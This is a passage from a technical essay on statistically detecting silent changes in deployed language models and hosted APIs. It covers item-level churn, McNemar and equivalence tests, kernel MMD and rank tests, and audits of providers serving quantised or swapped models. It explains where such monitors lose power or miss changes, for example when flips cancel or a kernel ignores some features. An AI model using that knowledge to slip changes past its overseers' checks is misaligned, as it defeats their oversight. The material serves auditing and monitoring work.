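A team that records which ticket produced each verdict can detect some changes that leave the overall pass rate the same. Suppose half of the tickets are about damaged goods and half are about late deliveries, and the agent passes 95% of each. After an update, it passes 99% of the damaged-goods tickets and 91% of the late-delivery tickets. The overall pass rate is still 95%, but a one-sided test on the late-delivery tickets alone would detect the fall with 80% power from about 500 runs of each version on those tickets. Measures of churn also rely on knowing which input produced each verdict.

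This is a sound objection to relying on the total, but pass/fail verdicts can still miss a change because the original argument also applies to each item. If every ticket passes as often as before, the verdicts have the same distribution as before, whether or not the team keeps the labels. This is true of the refund agent, because on every ticket in the suite, a refund without a lookup is as likely to be correct as a refund with one.

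If a team runs each ticket in a fixed suite once, instead of drawing prompts at random, the variance of the total number of passes is $\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)$, where $p_i$ is the pass rate on ticket $i$. When these rates move further apart but their average stays the same, the variance falls, and a test on the total would report a change slightly less often than it would for an unchanged model.

### Rewriting the evaluator

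The evaluator could detect this change by checking for the lookup. In principle, a suitable check exists whenever two output distributions differ, because their total variation distance is then above zero and the answer to some yes/no question about the output is "yes" at a different rate under each. A team that asked that question would detect the change with a test no more complicated than a pass-rate test.

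The check needed to detect a change depends on what changed, as OpenAI's missing test for sycophancy showed. Once a team has fixed its list of checks, a model can still change in any way that doesn't alter their results. Adding checks narrows the gap. MIT OpenCourseWare's notes include a theorem that an analyst can recover as much of the KL divergence as desired by sorting outputs into enough well-chosen categories, but the theorem doesn't help the analyst choose those categories before the change has happened.

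Each extra check also adds a chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent checks at the 5% level, the probability of at least one false alarm is 64%. The simplest correction is to run each check at the 0.25% level. This lowers the lookup test's power from 60% to 19% with 20 runs of each version, though with 100 runs of each it is still 98%. If a team writes a check after noticing something odd in the new outputs, it needs fresh runs to test whether the oddity is real.

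With samples of that size, a team can and should check every behaviour it knows it cares about, but those checks will not cover behaviour that nobody thought to specify.

### Changes that cost no passes

A change that leaves the pass rate alone is sometimes harmless, and a monitor needs some tolerance for harmless change. Whether such a change matters depends on what people use the output for and on whether the test prompts resemble the requests the deployed model receives.

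Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt (2026) show in *CAVEWOMAN* how much of an answer can change while its score stays the same. They gave eight models five sets of questions with short answers, such as a number, a letter or yes/no. One system prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning in full sentences. Another asked for a telegraphic style that people use to save on output costs, without articles, prepositions or conjunctions. For each model, a separate language model then judged whether the compressed and full replies to the same question logically implied each other.

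On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, GPT-5.4 scored 99.1% with both full and compressed replies, but only 30.6% of its compressed replies were equivalent to the full ones by this standard. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 98.7% with both, and 20.7% of its compressed replies were equivalent. A pass-rate test on the ARC-Easy answers would have detected no change in either model. Across the six models that the study classes as non-reasoning, 51.9% of all compressed replies were correct but not equivalent to the full ones.

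The 51.9% figure is probably a poor measure of how much the meaning changed, because many compressed replies just leave things out. When asked whether a Harry Potter attraction is a roller coaster, one model first cited a passage that describes it as an indoor steel roller coaster. In the telegraphic style, it answered only "Yes," which doesn't imply the explanation it replaced.

Adeyemi and colleagues tried to rule out length as the cause by cutting the full replies to the length of the compressed ones, and the rate rose to 80.4%. But a full reply usually ends with its conclusion, so cutting it often removes the statement that the two replies share. When the researchers instead tested whether the compressed replies implied the correct answer, only 11.4% were correct but failed the test. The study also had no null test comparing two ordinary replies from the same model, so some of the measured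 difference may be normal variation in wording.

Even with these reservations, the study is good evidence that an edit to the system prompt can leave accuracy steady while greatly changing the text around the answer. Adeyemi and colleagues point out that this doesn't matter to a system that uses only the final answer, but it does matter where people read the text itself, as in transcripts, audit trails and displays of the model's reasoning.

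The refund agent's change matters for a different reason. Its tests leave out the cases where skipping the lookup does harm. Suppose 1% of real tickets have made-up order numbers, and the agent pays them whenever it skips the lookup. In a month with 100,000 tickets, the old version would pay about 100 false claims and the new one about 400. The number would grow if fraudsters noticed. Someone has to suspect the problem before adding false orders to the test suite, and a rise in skipped lookups would be a reason to suspect it.

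### When the pass rate is the best statistic

The pass-rate test is the efficient choice when correctness is the only thing that changes. Suppose an update raises a model's failure rate from 5% to 15% without changing what its passing or failing outputs look like. Each passing output is now 0.89 times as probable as before, and each failing output is three times as probable. Once an analyst knows whether an output passed, the rest of the output doesn't help tell the versions apart.

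Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic. In an example from MIT OpenCourseWare's notes, the number of heads in a series of independent coin tosses contains all the information in the tosses about the coin's bias. The data-processing inequality becomes an equality exactly when the summary is sufficient. Here the outputs provide 0.10 bits of evidence per run, and the verdicts preserve all of it.

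If only the pass rate has changed, a test that combines ten uncorrelated quantities, including the pass rate, needs about twice as many runs for 80% power as a test on the pass rate alone. A team that cares mainly about correct answers, and can mark them reliably, should therefore keep its pass-rate test and add others alongside it.

The marking does have to be reliable, because the pass rate can also change when correctness has not. In Adeyemi and colleagues' study, GPT-4o's score on university and school science questions rose from 71.2% to 85.1% in the telegraphic style. The share of replies from which the marking program could extract an answer also rose, by 16.8 percentage points, and Adeyemi and colleagues do not count the higher score as better reasoning.

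## Answers that change while the score does not

An evaluation that stores a verdict for each item lets a team compare two versions item by item. Suppose both versions of a model answer the same 200 questions once each, with these results:

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | $d = 172$ | $b = 12$ |
| Old version fails | $c = 4$ | $a = 12$ |

The pass rate falls from 92% (184 passes) to 88% (176). Twelve items broke, meaning that only the old version passed them, and four healed. With $N$ items in total,

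$$\text{net loss} = \frac{b-c}{N}, \qquad \text{churn} = \frac{b+c}{N},$$

so the net loss is 4 points and the churn, or flip rate, is 8%. Opposite flips cancel in the net loss but add up in the churn. If eight items had broken and eight had healed, churn would still be 8%, but the pass rate would not have moved.

### Testing for a net loss

In 1947 the statistician Quinn McNemar noted that two percentages from the same cases are not independent, and that only the cases whose result changed help to decide whether the percentages differ. If the two versions have the same true pass rate, an item that flips is equally likely to break or to heal. McNemar's statistic measures how far the flips depart from an even split:

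$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}.$$

Under the null hypothesis, the test statistic roughly follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. In the example, it is $8^2/16 = 4$, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.046.

Kübler and colleagues use an exact one-sided version, since people who compress a model mainly want to know whether it got worse. The p-value is the probability of at least $b$ heads in $b+c$ tosses of a fair coin:

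$$p = \sum_{k=b}^{b+c} \binom{b+c}{k} \Big/ 2^{\,b+c}.$$

The probability of twelve or more heads in sixteen tosses of a fair coin is 0.038. A one-sided test that ignored the pairing would give a p-value of about 0.09 for the same two pass rates.

Pairing helps because the items that both versions pass, or both fail, no longer add noise. The variance of the observed net loss is about $f/N$, where $f$ is the true churn. With separate samples of $N$ items and a pass rate of $\pi$, it would be $2\pi(1-\pi)/N$. Kübler and colleagues give a pass rate of 50% and churn of 10% as usual values for compressed models, and at those values pairing cuts the variance to a fifth. For a true net loss of $\delta$, the power formula for a one-sided test becomes

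$$\Phi\!\left(\delta\sqrt{N/f} - z_\alpha\right).$$

For 2,000 items and a 5% false-alarm rate, this gives:

| Design | Power if the net loss is 2 points | Power if flips balance |
|---|---|---|
| Paired, 4% churn | 99.8% | 5% |
| Paired, 10% churn | 88% | 5% |
| Paired, 20% churn | 64% | 5% |
| Separate samples, pass rate near 50% | 35% | 5% |

Pairing results by item adds no power to detect a change in which items are as likely to flip from pass to fail as from fail to pass. McNemar's test compares the number of flips in each direction, and those numbers are equal on average whether 1% of items flip or 40% do.

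Kübler and colleagues compared altered copies of Llama-3.1-8B with the original on 25,282 questions from six benchmarks. Two of the copies had almost the same churn:

| Copy | Broke | Healed | Net loss | Churn | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit copy of the model (FP8) | 1,095 | 1,106 | −0.04 points | 8.7% | 0.60 |
| Original weights, 8-bit working memory (KV-FP8) | 1,241 | 1,042 | 0.79 points | 9.0% | 0.00002 |

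Flips can also cancel between benchmarks. In another copy, 577 answers across all benchmarks went from right to wrong and 549 from wrong to right (p = 0.21). But on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, 17 went from right to wrong and only 4 the other way. Kübler and colleagues therefore add a test that compares the largest standardised loss on any one benchmark with the largest that chance would produce. For this copy, its p-value is 0.014. They report a loss if any of three such tests gives a p-value below 0.05. This rule guarantees only that the false-alarm rate is at most 15%, although the rate in their simulations was usually lower.

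They also recommend dropping items that are unlikely to flip. On MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 multiple-choice exam questions, over 5,000 questions received the same verdict in all ten slightly randomised runs of the original model. The trimmed set kept 86% of the flips in a 4-bit copy and 89% of those caused by 8-bit working memory. Trimming saves money, but it can't reveal a change on a dropped question the model used to get right every time.

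### How much churn a steady score can hide

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "flips" for compressed language models in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*. They tested six ways of quantising models on seven benchmarks. Accuracy changed by no more than about 2 points, but up to 13.6% of verdicts flipped between correct and incorrect.

In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) measured the same thing across public evaluation records. Each of the 1,707 comparisons is between a compressed model and its original on one task, and the models range from 1.3 billion to 405 billion parameters. Median churn was 12.0%, about five times the median absolute change in accuracy, which was 2.2 points. The two accuracies were identical in 145 comparisons, but some items had still flipped in 128 of these.

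The most extreme of the 128 involved 198 questions from one subject in MMLU, an older set of exam questions. Compression changed 17.17% of the answers from right to wrong and 17.17% from wrong to right, so about a third of the verdicts changed. McNemar's test correctly gave a p-value of 1.0, since nothing in the data suggests a net change. An exact tie is not very surprising in so small a set, because 68 flips that are equally likely to go either way split 34 to 34 about 10% of the time.

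The factor of five depends on the churn rate $f$ and the number of test items $N$, so it cannot be assumed for other evaluations. When flips in either direction are equally likely, the net change is only sampling noise of typical size $\sqrt{f/N}$, so the ratio of churn to net change grows with $\sqrt{fN}$. A test set four times as large would roughly double the ratio. Churn itself is more informative. Its median was 13.7% in community-made copies of models from around 2023 and 4.8% in one vendor's newer releases.

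Compression changes wrong answers more often than right ones. Dutta and colleagues use this to explain why so many wrong answers become right, even though a random change on a four-option question would usually land on one of the three wrong options. They attribute the difference to the gap between the model's probabilities for its two most likely options, which tends to be smaller when the model is wrong. In a 4-bit copy of Llama2-70B, 5.0% of right answers changed, compared with 13.2% of wrong ones.

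If a model with those rates answered half the questions correctly, 2.5% of all items would change from right to wrong. Another 6.6% would change from a wrong answer to a different answer, and if a third of these landed on the right option, as expected by chance, 2.2% of all items would change from wrong to right. At 65% accuracy, the same calculation gives 3.3% changing to wrong and 1.5% changing to right, so the score would stay about the same only if changed wrong answers landed on the right option more often than chance. Dutta and colleagues report that they typically do. This is only a tendency, and a particular update may lose far more right answers than it gains.

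Flips on exam questions may also indicate damage elsewhere. When Dutta and colleagues had GPT-4 grade free-form conversations, compressed models with many flips did significantly worse than the originals.

Their definition leaves out changes from one wrong answer to another. Including them would have raised the figures for multiple-choice questions by 20–40%. In Singh's comparison of two 4-bit copies of Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 school mathematics problems, the copies scored within 0.58 points of each other, but 17.7% of verdicts and 28.7% of answers differed. Where answers are short enough to compare directly, counting changed answers detects more than counting changed verdicts.

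### A model that disagrees with itself

Because sampling is random, churn is usually above zero even when nothing has changed, so it needs a baseline.

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), a well-known early study of drift, compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-3.5 answered nearly all of 1,506 opinion-survey questions in both months, but 27% of its answers changed between versions. Rerunning the March version changed 2.8% of its answers, and rerunning the June version changed 7.0%, so randomness explains only a small part of the 27%. Kaplan calls these rerun figures the closest published counterpart to a null test.

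On a US medical licensing exam, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by 0.8 points while 27.9% of its answers changed. The survey's rerun figures are not a reliable baseline for that 27.9%, because the model reasoned at length before answering the exam questions, so its answers could vary more between runs.

Rounding errors can change a model's answers between runs even when it always picks its most likely token. When Kübler and colleagues repeated an identical run, 1.3% of verdicts flipped. Changing the hardware or serving software, which should make no difference, raised this to up to 2.8%. Of the 331 flips in the identical rerun, 328 were on a set of 5,000 hard mathematics problems and none were on MMLU-Pro. A baseline should therefore use the same items and settings as the comparison.

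Kübler and colleagues conclude that there is no principled way to state a null hypothesis about flips. They criticise a rule of thumb that treats 5% churn as a sign of damage, because it would flag the 8-bit copy that lost no accuracy. The objection is good if the aim is to detect regressions. But when the aim is to detect behavioural drift, that copy's 8.7% churn is a real finding, because the harmless variations never produced more than 2.8%.

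A null hypothesis is also available: that two versions disagree with each other no more than each disagrees with itself. Let $p_i$ and $q_i$ be the old and new pass rates on item $i$. Two independent runs of the old version disagree with probability $2p_i(1-p_i)$, and two runs of the new one with probability $2q_i(1-q_i)$. Subtracting the average of these from the disagreement between versions gives

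$$p_i(1-q_i) + q_i(1-p_i) - \big[p_i(1-p_i) + q_i(1-q_i)\big] = (p_i - q_i)^2.$$

The excess churn is therefore the average squared change in an item's pass rate. Changes in opposite directions can't cancel, and the excess is zero only if every item passes as often as before. An analyst can test for excess churn by running each version at least twice on every item and shuffling the version labels within items. For GPT-3.5's survey answers, the same subtraction leaves an excess of about 22 points.

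Squaring makes small shifts hard to detect. If the pass rate on every item falls from 90% to 80%, the two versions disagree on 26% of items, while two runs of the same version disagree on an average of 25%. An ordinary pass-rate test is much better at detecting that change. Excess churn is most useful when a minority of items change a lot. It can't detect the change in the refund agent, whose pass rate on every ticket stayed at 95%, because any two runs disagree on 9.5% of tickets, whichever versions they come from.

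Repeated runs can also show which questions changed. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) ran 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times on each of two small Qwen models from successive generations. Accuracy rose by 2.8 points, but by Cacioli's criterion 15.3% of questions improved and 12.7% got worse. At least half of the changed questions gained or lost nine or more correct answers out of ten, far more than chance would produce.

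The criterion is too lenient for smaller shifts. It treats a difference of two correct answers in ten as reliable, but a question that an unchanged model gets right half the time would show a difference at least that large in about half of all comparisons. Cacioli's warning about single runs relies on this criterion. Between two Llama versions, comparing one run of each without random sampling missed 179 of the 425 questions that the criterion classed as changed. It also flagged 329 questions, 83 of which the criterion classed as unchanged. Some of the 425 were probably noise, so the true miss rate for single runs may be lower than 42%.

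### When the marking changes

Verdicts can also flip when the model's output stays the same. When Singh changed only the filter that extracts the final answer from each reply, one model's score on the school mathematics problems rose from 0.232 to 0.566. This increase was larger than any compression effect in the study.

In other cases, the marking program turns a slight change in the output into a large change in the score. When Chen and colleagues submitted GPT-4's code directly to an online judge, the share it accepted fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. The June version had started to put formatting marks around its code. With the extra text removed, the share rose from 52% to 70%. Both results are correct, because the code had improved but a program that ran the replies directly would have broken.

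A team that stores raw outputs can re-mark those from both versions with the same evaluator, which rules out a change in the marking software as the cause. It can then read a sample of the flipped items to see whether the substance or only the format changed.

### Showing that accuracy has stayed nearly the same

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof in McNemar's test. The team first sets an equivalence margin $m$, the smallest difference it would count as a change. The null hypothesis is that the true difference is at least $m$ in either direction. The team then runs two one-sided tests (TOST), one against a loss of $m$ or more and one against a gain of $m$ or more. If both reject at the 5% level, the team can claim the pass rates are equivalent within $\pm m$. This amounts to checking that a 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin.

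Singh gives the number of paired items needed as

$$n = \frac{(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2 f}{m^2}.$$

For MMLU, where median churn under compression is 14.0%, a margin of two points requires 2,164 items. GPQA is harder, but its median churn is only 4.8%, so the same margin requires 749 items. Halving the margin quadruples the number of items required for each benchmark.

Singh describes these as sample sizes for 80% power when the true difference is zero, but they give only about 60%. The observed difference can fall outside the accepted range on either side, and each of these failures has a probability of 20%:

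$$\text{power} = 2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{f/n}} - z_\alpha\right) - 1 = 2(0.80) - 1 = 0.60.$$

Replacing $z_\beta$ with $z_{\beta/2}$, which is 1.282 here, restores the power to 80% and raises the number of MMLU items needed to about 3,000. If the new version is really one point worse, the test has to distinguish a one-point loss from a two-point loss, which takes about 8,700 items.

Singh also audited 16 published claims that a compressed model matched its original. None came with a margin set in advance or with item-level results for the benchmarks in question. Eleven included enough detail to assess, and ten of those used enough questions for a two-point margin and would still pass with the corrected formula. But outsiders can't check their churn without the item-level results.

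An equivalence test on accuracy does not measure churn. Suppose 17% of 100,000 items change from right to wrong and another 17% change from wrong to right. The 90% confidence interval for the net change is about 0.3 points either side of zero, so the new version easily passes with a two-point margin, even though a third of the verdicts have flipped. High churn increases the number of items needed to pass, but a version with high churn can still pass if the test set is large enough.

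A team that wants to claim that its model's answers are stable needs a separate limit on churn. If 30 of 1,000 verdicts flip, the upper 95% confidence limit for churn is about 4%. The team can compare that limit with the churn between reruns of the old version.

### Predicting flips from changes in probability

A team that can read a model's token probabilities can also measure how far they have moved, for example with KL divergence. Dutta and colleagues found that compressed models ranked almost the same by KL divergence as by flips on MMLU, with a rank correlation of 0.98. A team cannot work out from this correlation how many flips to expect at a given divergence.

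*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) relates changes in next-token probabilities to changes in the most likely token. Felicio fed identical text to 19 open models and 802 altered copies of them, and compared the next-token probabilities at each position. The share of positions where the most likely token changed was close to the average total variation. The median ratio of the two was 1.05, and for 95% of copies the ratio was between 0.89 and 1.29.

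KL divergence is harder to convert into a number of flips. A small disturbance of size $\varepsilon$ changes the gap between the top two tokens in proportion to $\varepsilon$, but KL divergence grows with $\varepsilon^2$. The number of flips is therefore proportional to the square root of the divergence, and halving the divergence removes only about 30% of them. The conversion factor also varies fourfold between models and texts, so KL figures from different evaluations are hard to compare.

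Neither KL divergence nor the share of changed tokens shows whether the changes do harm. Felicio compared two ways of pruning Gemma-3-4B (removing some of its weights) that produced the same KL divergence and nearly the same share of changed tokens. One lowered accuracy by 33.3 points and the other raised it by 4.8.

The link between total variation and flips also depends on what changed in the model. Khan and Tiwari (2026), in *Sirius-Tiamat*, studied a small model that reads a question and assigns a probability to each of several named options. Total variation tracked flips when they rounded the model's weights but not when they deleted layers.

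Deleting six layers changed only 0.9% of the model's decisions on questions like those in its training data, but 9.1% on 800 questions from public benchmarks. The average gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy also rose from 5.9% to 39.2%. Counting changed decisions only on familiar questions would have missed nearly all of this.

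## Testing whether the whole distribution of outputs has changed

Counting changed answers works when answers are short enough to match exactly. A model that writes paragraphs rarely writes the same one twice, so nearly every reply would count as changed even if the model had not. For free text, an analyst needs a graded measure of similarity between replies and a test that compares whole samples.

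### Maximum mean discrepancy

The usual choice is maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which Arthur Gretton and colleagues set out as a two-sample test in 2012. If a model hasn't changed, an old reply and a new one are on average as similar as two old replies or two new ones. If it has changed, replies from the same version tend to resemble each other more. The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose a kernel, which is a function $k(y,y')$ that gives the similarity of two outputs.
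2. Average the kernel over pairs of old outputs, over pairs of new outputs, and over mixed pairs with one of each.
3. Add the two same-version averages and subtract twice the mixed average. With $y, y'$ for old outputs and $z, z'$ for new ones,

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(y,y') + \mathbb{E}\,k(z,z') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(y,z).$$

4. Shuffle the version labels to get a p-value, as in the permutation test on the refund agent's lookups.

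With several prompts, the analyst compares only replies to the same prompt and averages the results.

Suppose a support model receives one prompt, from a customer who wants money back for a broken kettle. It offers a card refund, offers store credit, or wrongly refuses, and the evaluator accepts either offer. Before an update, the probabilities of these answers are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Afterwards they are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The pass rate is 80% both times, though far fewer customers now get a card refund. Two simple kernels give very different results:

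| Kernel equals 1 if two outputs have | Two old outputs | Two new outputs | One of each | Squared MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the same verdict | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0 |
| the same answer | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.18 |

With the exact-match kernel, the squared MMD is the sum of the squared changes in probability, $0.3^2 + 0.3^2 + 0^2 = 0.18$. *AgentProv* (2026), a method for auditing agents, applies the same calculation to how often an agent picks each tool from a fixed list. The refund agent's lookups fell from 90% of runs to 60%, which also gives a squared MMD of 0.18.

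Sampling noise can hide this difference when there are few runs. If ten runs of each version matched these probabilities exactly, about 28% of shuffles would give a value at least as large, so the analyst could not report a change. With fifty runs of each and the same proportions, the p-value would be below 0.01. A chi-squared test on the three counts, which measures much the same thing, needs about 42 runs of each version for 80% power.

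### How the kernel limits what a test can detect

Every kernel corresponds to a list of features of an output, and the squared MMD is the squared distance between the two versions' average features. A change that doesn't affect any of those averages gives an MMD of zero. The pass-rate test is the special case in which the only feature is the verdict, so it can't detect a change that leaves the pass rate the same.

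Some kernels have enough features that the MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Statisticians call kernels with a strong form of this property universal. The exact-match kernel is universal, and so is one that counts the substrings two texts share, though it is slow to compute. With a universal kernel, the test's power against any fixed change approaches 100% as the sample grows, but the sample needed may be enormous, as it is for exact matching on long texts.

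Gao and colleagues therefore prefer a non-universal kernel that counts the positions at which two replies have the same token. They name it after the Hamming distance, which counts the positions at which two strings differ. Two replies that share some words in the same places count as partly similar, so even a small sample of long texts contains some evidence.

The Hamming MMD test uses only how often each token appears at each position, so it can miss changes in how tokens go together. Suppose a model's two-word replies used to be "Yes, refunded" or "No, declined", each half the time. After an update they are "Yes, declined" or "No, refunded", again in equal shares. Every reply now contradicts itself, but each word is as common in its position as before, so the Hamming MMD is exactly zero, while the MMD with an exact-match kernel is 1.0.

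### Why long outputs reduce power

Long outputs are also a problem for universal kernels. Gao and colleagues calculate that 25 prompts, with Llama-3 replies of up to 50 tokens, allow about $10^{256}$ different prompt–reply pairs.

The statistical literature studies tests for a change in distribution using vectors of numbers. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014) argue in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* that tests based on maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can lose power as the number of dimensions grows. The error in estimating MMD doesn't grow with dimension, but the true MMD can shrink until it is small relative to the error. The proof that the error doesn't grow was one source of the mistaken belief that MMD tests work equally well in any number of dimensions.

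Another source was the choice of examples. In some earlier simulations, the average shifted by one unit in every dimension, so each added dimension gave the test more evidence. Reddi and colleagues argue that a fair comparison holds the KL divergence constant, for example by shifting the average in only one dimension. When they did this in simulations, power fell as dimensions were added, whatever the kernel's bandwidth (the distance within which two points count as similar).

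For normal distributions with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $d$ dimensions, whose averages differ by $\delta$, they derive

$$\text{MMD}^2 \approx \frac{\delta^2}{e\,\sigma^2\,(d+2)},$$

where $e$ is about 2.718. This is for a bandwidth near the median distance between points, a common default. Going from 100 dimensions to 1,000 cuts the squared MMD almost tenfold, although the amount of evidence in the data is the same. A much smaller bandwidth makes it shrink exponentially. The median isn't a safe default either, because with another family of distributions it also led to exponential shrinkage.

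The shrinkage does not by itself prove a loss of power, because the sampling noise also depends on the kernel, and Reddi and colleagues say their work leaves the question partly open. Five years later, *A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions* (2019) still described these tests' behaviour in high dimensions as "pretty unexplored". It also found that a related test for dependence between two long vectors has no useful power when the dependence is nonlinear and the individual components are uncorrelated. Testing for dependence is a different problem from detecting drift, but this case resembles the self-contradicting replies, where only the way the parts combine changes.

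Text is a less extreme case than these examples, because only a few tokens are plausible at most positions. But if an update changes one sentence in a long reply, the unchanged sentences still add noise to a comparison of whole replies.

### Model Equality Testing

The main evidence on how well MMD works for language models comes from Gao and colleagues' simulations. They took 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles, each 100 characters long, in English, German, Spanish, French and Russian, and asked models to continue them for up to 50 tokens. They compared each of five models at full 32-bit precision with its 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions, and with a version that had a watermark (a statistical pattern added to the text so that its source is recognisable). They estimated power from 100 simulated tests at the 5% level, and repeated everything with ten different sets of prompts.

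With an average of ten replies per prompt from each version, or 250 in all, the Hamming test had a median power of 77.4%. The median conceals large differences between models:

| Model | Watermark | 4-bit copy | 8-bit copy | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 100% | 93% | 79% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 62% | 100% | 8% | 5% |
| Llama-3 70B | 97% | 100% | 100% | 7% |
| Mistral 7B | 72% | 89% | 30% | 4% |
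| Gemma-2 9B (an additional model) | 43% | 12% | 6% | 6% |

The last column gives the false-alarm rate, so the test had essentially no power against the 8-bit copy of Gemma-2 9B.

The test with the Hamming kernel was also weak against 16-bit copies, and its power rose only slowly with more data, while other tests eventually reached full power. Gao and colleagues infer that 16-bit and 32-bit models differ in ways that the Hamming kernel hardly captures, so this is a practical example of a change that a non-universal kernel can miss. The change may matter little to customers, since these models are commonly run at 16-bit precision.

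For most other changes, the less general Hamming kernel did much better. On the mixed-language prompts, the Hamming test detected a 4-bit copy 93% of the time and the exact-match test only 5%. On programming problems, where different runs are more likely to produce identical code, the exact-match test's detection rate reached 77%.

The test also detected a single pass of fine-tuning on 1,000 examples more than half the time, even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts were still Wikipedia fragments. A team can therefore sometimes detect an update without guessing its subject.

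Customers usually receive text rather than tokens, so they have to compare characters, which lowers power. The power to detect a 4-bit copy of Llama-3 8B fell from 93% to 38%, and increasing the sample to 50 replies per prompt raised it to about 100%. A replacement model from a different family was easy to detect even with ten replies per prompt.

Power also depended heavily on the prompts. The test detected an 8-bit copy in every trial with French fragments but in only 11% of trials with English ones. A team can therefore choose prompts that are more sensitive to changes, as Chauvin and colleagues do to make detection cheaper.

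It can also ask for short answers, which make exact matching practical again. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, study relays, which are companies that resell access to other companies' models. They use five prompts that ask for a choice from a short list, such as a number or a colour, and send each one 50 times. A chi-squared test compares the answers to each prompt with 1,000 stored answers from a trusted source. The five p-values $p_j$ then go into a combined statistic,

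$$T = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} \tan\!\big[\pi(\tfrac{1}{2} - p_j)\big],$$

in which one very small p-value outweighs several unremarkable ones. A p-value of 0.001 and four of 0.5 combine to about 0.005.

Miao and colleagues tried all 240 ways of substituting one of 16 recent models for another. For the four models whose costs they analysed, the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time, and each audit cost $0.003 to $0.048. This is strong evidence that cheap tests can detect a swapped model, but much weaker evidence that they can detect small updates to the same model, because the experiment included only swaps between named models.

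### The endpoints of summer 2024

Gao and colleagues also applied their test to 31 commercial endpoints that served four Llama models in the summer of 2024. They treated both 32-bit and 16-bit weights as legitimate, and reported a difference only if the test rejected both at the 1% level. They repeated each test on ten samples and flagged an endpoint if at least half of the tests rejected. Each audit cost a dollar or less.

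The test flagged 11 of the 31 endpoints: all four at Amazon Bedrock, all four at Perplexity, two at Groq and one at Fireworks. Two of these were borderline, with rejection rates of 58% and 59%, and an endpoint at Replicate was not quite flagged, at 48%.

The 20 other endpoints were not necessarily faithful copies. When Gao and colleagues put their own altered copies through the same audit, it never flagged an 8-bit copy of Llama-3 8B, and it flagged one of Llama-3.1 8B only 12% of the time. Together AI had disclosed that it used quantisation, but all four of its endpoints passed. (Percy Liang, one of the researchers, is a co-founder of Together AI, which the paper discloses.)

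These results are dated, since one of the nine providers withdrew its endpoint that August and the others have had more than two years to change theirs. The later hourly tracking by Chauvin and colleagues is better evidence on whether silent changes still happen. It found suspected changes at seven of ten providers.

An audit of this kind needs the original weights. *From Models to Services* (2026), a review of security methods for hosted models, points out that customers of a closed model can compare the API only with its own past outputs. That is enough to detect drift, but a customer must save the baseline before the change, because the old version may not be available afterwards. Enlarging the baseline has a limited benefit. When Gao and colleagues kept the API sample at 250 replies and increased the reference sample up to fortyfold, power rose only slightly for most tests.

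### Ranking a reply among the model's own

An analyst who has the original weights can also use the probabilities that the model assigns to each token. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, do this with only one API call per prompt:

1. Send a prompt to the API once, and run a trusted local copy of the model on it 100 times.
2. Score every reply with the local copy. At each position, rank all possible tokens from most to least probable, find the rank of the token that the reply actually used, and average the logarithms of these ranks. A reply made entirely of the model's first choices scores zero.
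3. Find the share of local replies that score lower than the API's reply, splitting ties at random. This gives a number $r_i$ between 0 and 1.
4. Repeat for $n$ prompts. If the API serves the same model, the $r_i$ are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

To measure how uneven they are, Zhu and colleagues sort them into increasing order, $r_{(1)} \le \dots \le r_{(n)}$, and calculate the Cramér–von Mises statistic, which adds up their squared distances from evenly spaced values:

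$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(r_{(i)} - \frac{i - 0.5}{n}\Big)^2 + \frac{1}{12n}.$$

They were interested in dishonest providers who send only some requests to an altered model, so they averaged power over every share of altered requests from 0% to 100%. A useless test at the 5% level would score about 0.05 on this measure. With 100 API calls per test, the results for quantised copies were:

| Copy | Rank test | Hamming MMD |
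|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 8-bit | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| Gemma-2 9B, 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Gemma-2 9B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.043 |

The rank test was better on all three 4-bit copies, and neither test was reliable on any 8-bit copy. Hidden jailbreak instructions were much easier to detect, and both tests scored at least 0.75 on them.

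In this comparison, the two tests used the same number of API calls but different amounts of other data. The rank test used 10,000 local replies and their token probabilities, while the MMD test used 10 prompts with 10 replies each. Their false-alarm rates may also differ. When Zhu and colleagues ran the same model on two types of chip, the MMD test reported a difference 8–14% of the time and the rank test 6–9%.

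The rank test can also miss changes, because pooling the $r_i$ across prompts lets opposite shifts cancel. For example, if an update moved all the $r_i$ into the lower half of the range on half of the prompts and into the upper half on the others, the pooled values could still be spread evenly.

The evidence is much stronger when the provider and the auditor share the random seed used to sample tokens. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (*DiFR*, 2025) found that more than 98% of tokens then match exactly, and that 300 tokens are enough to identify a 4-bit copy almost perfectly. Like the rank test, this method requires a trusted copy of the model, so it can't help a customer who has only past replies from a closed model.

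### Tests on features of the text

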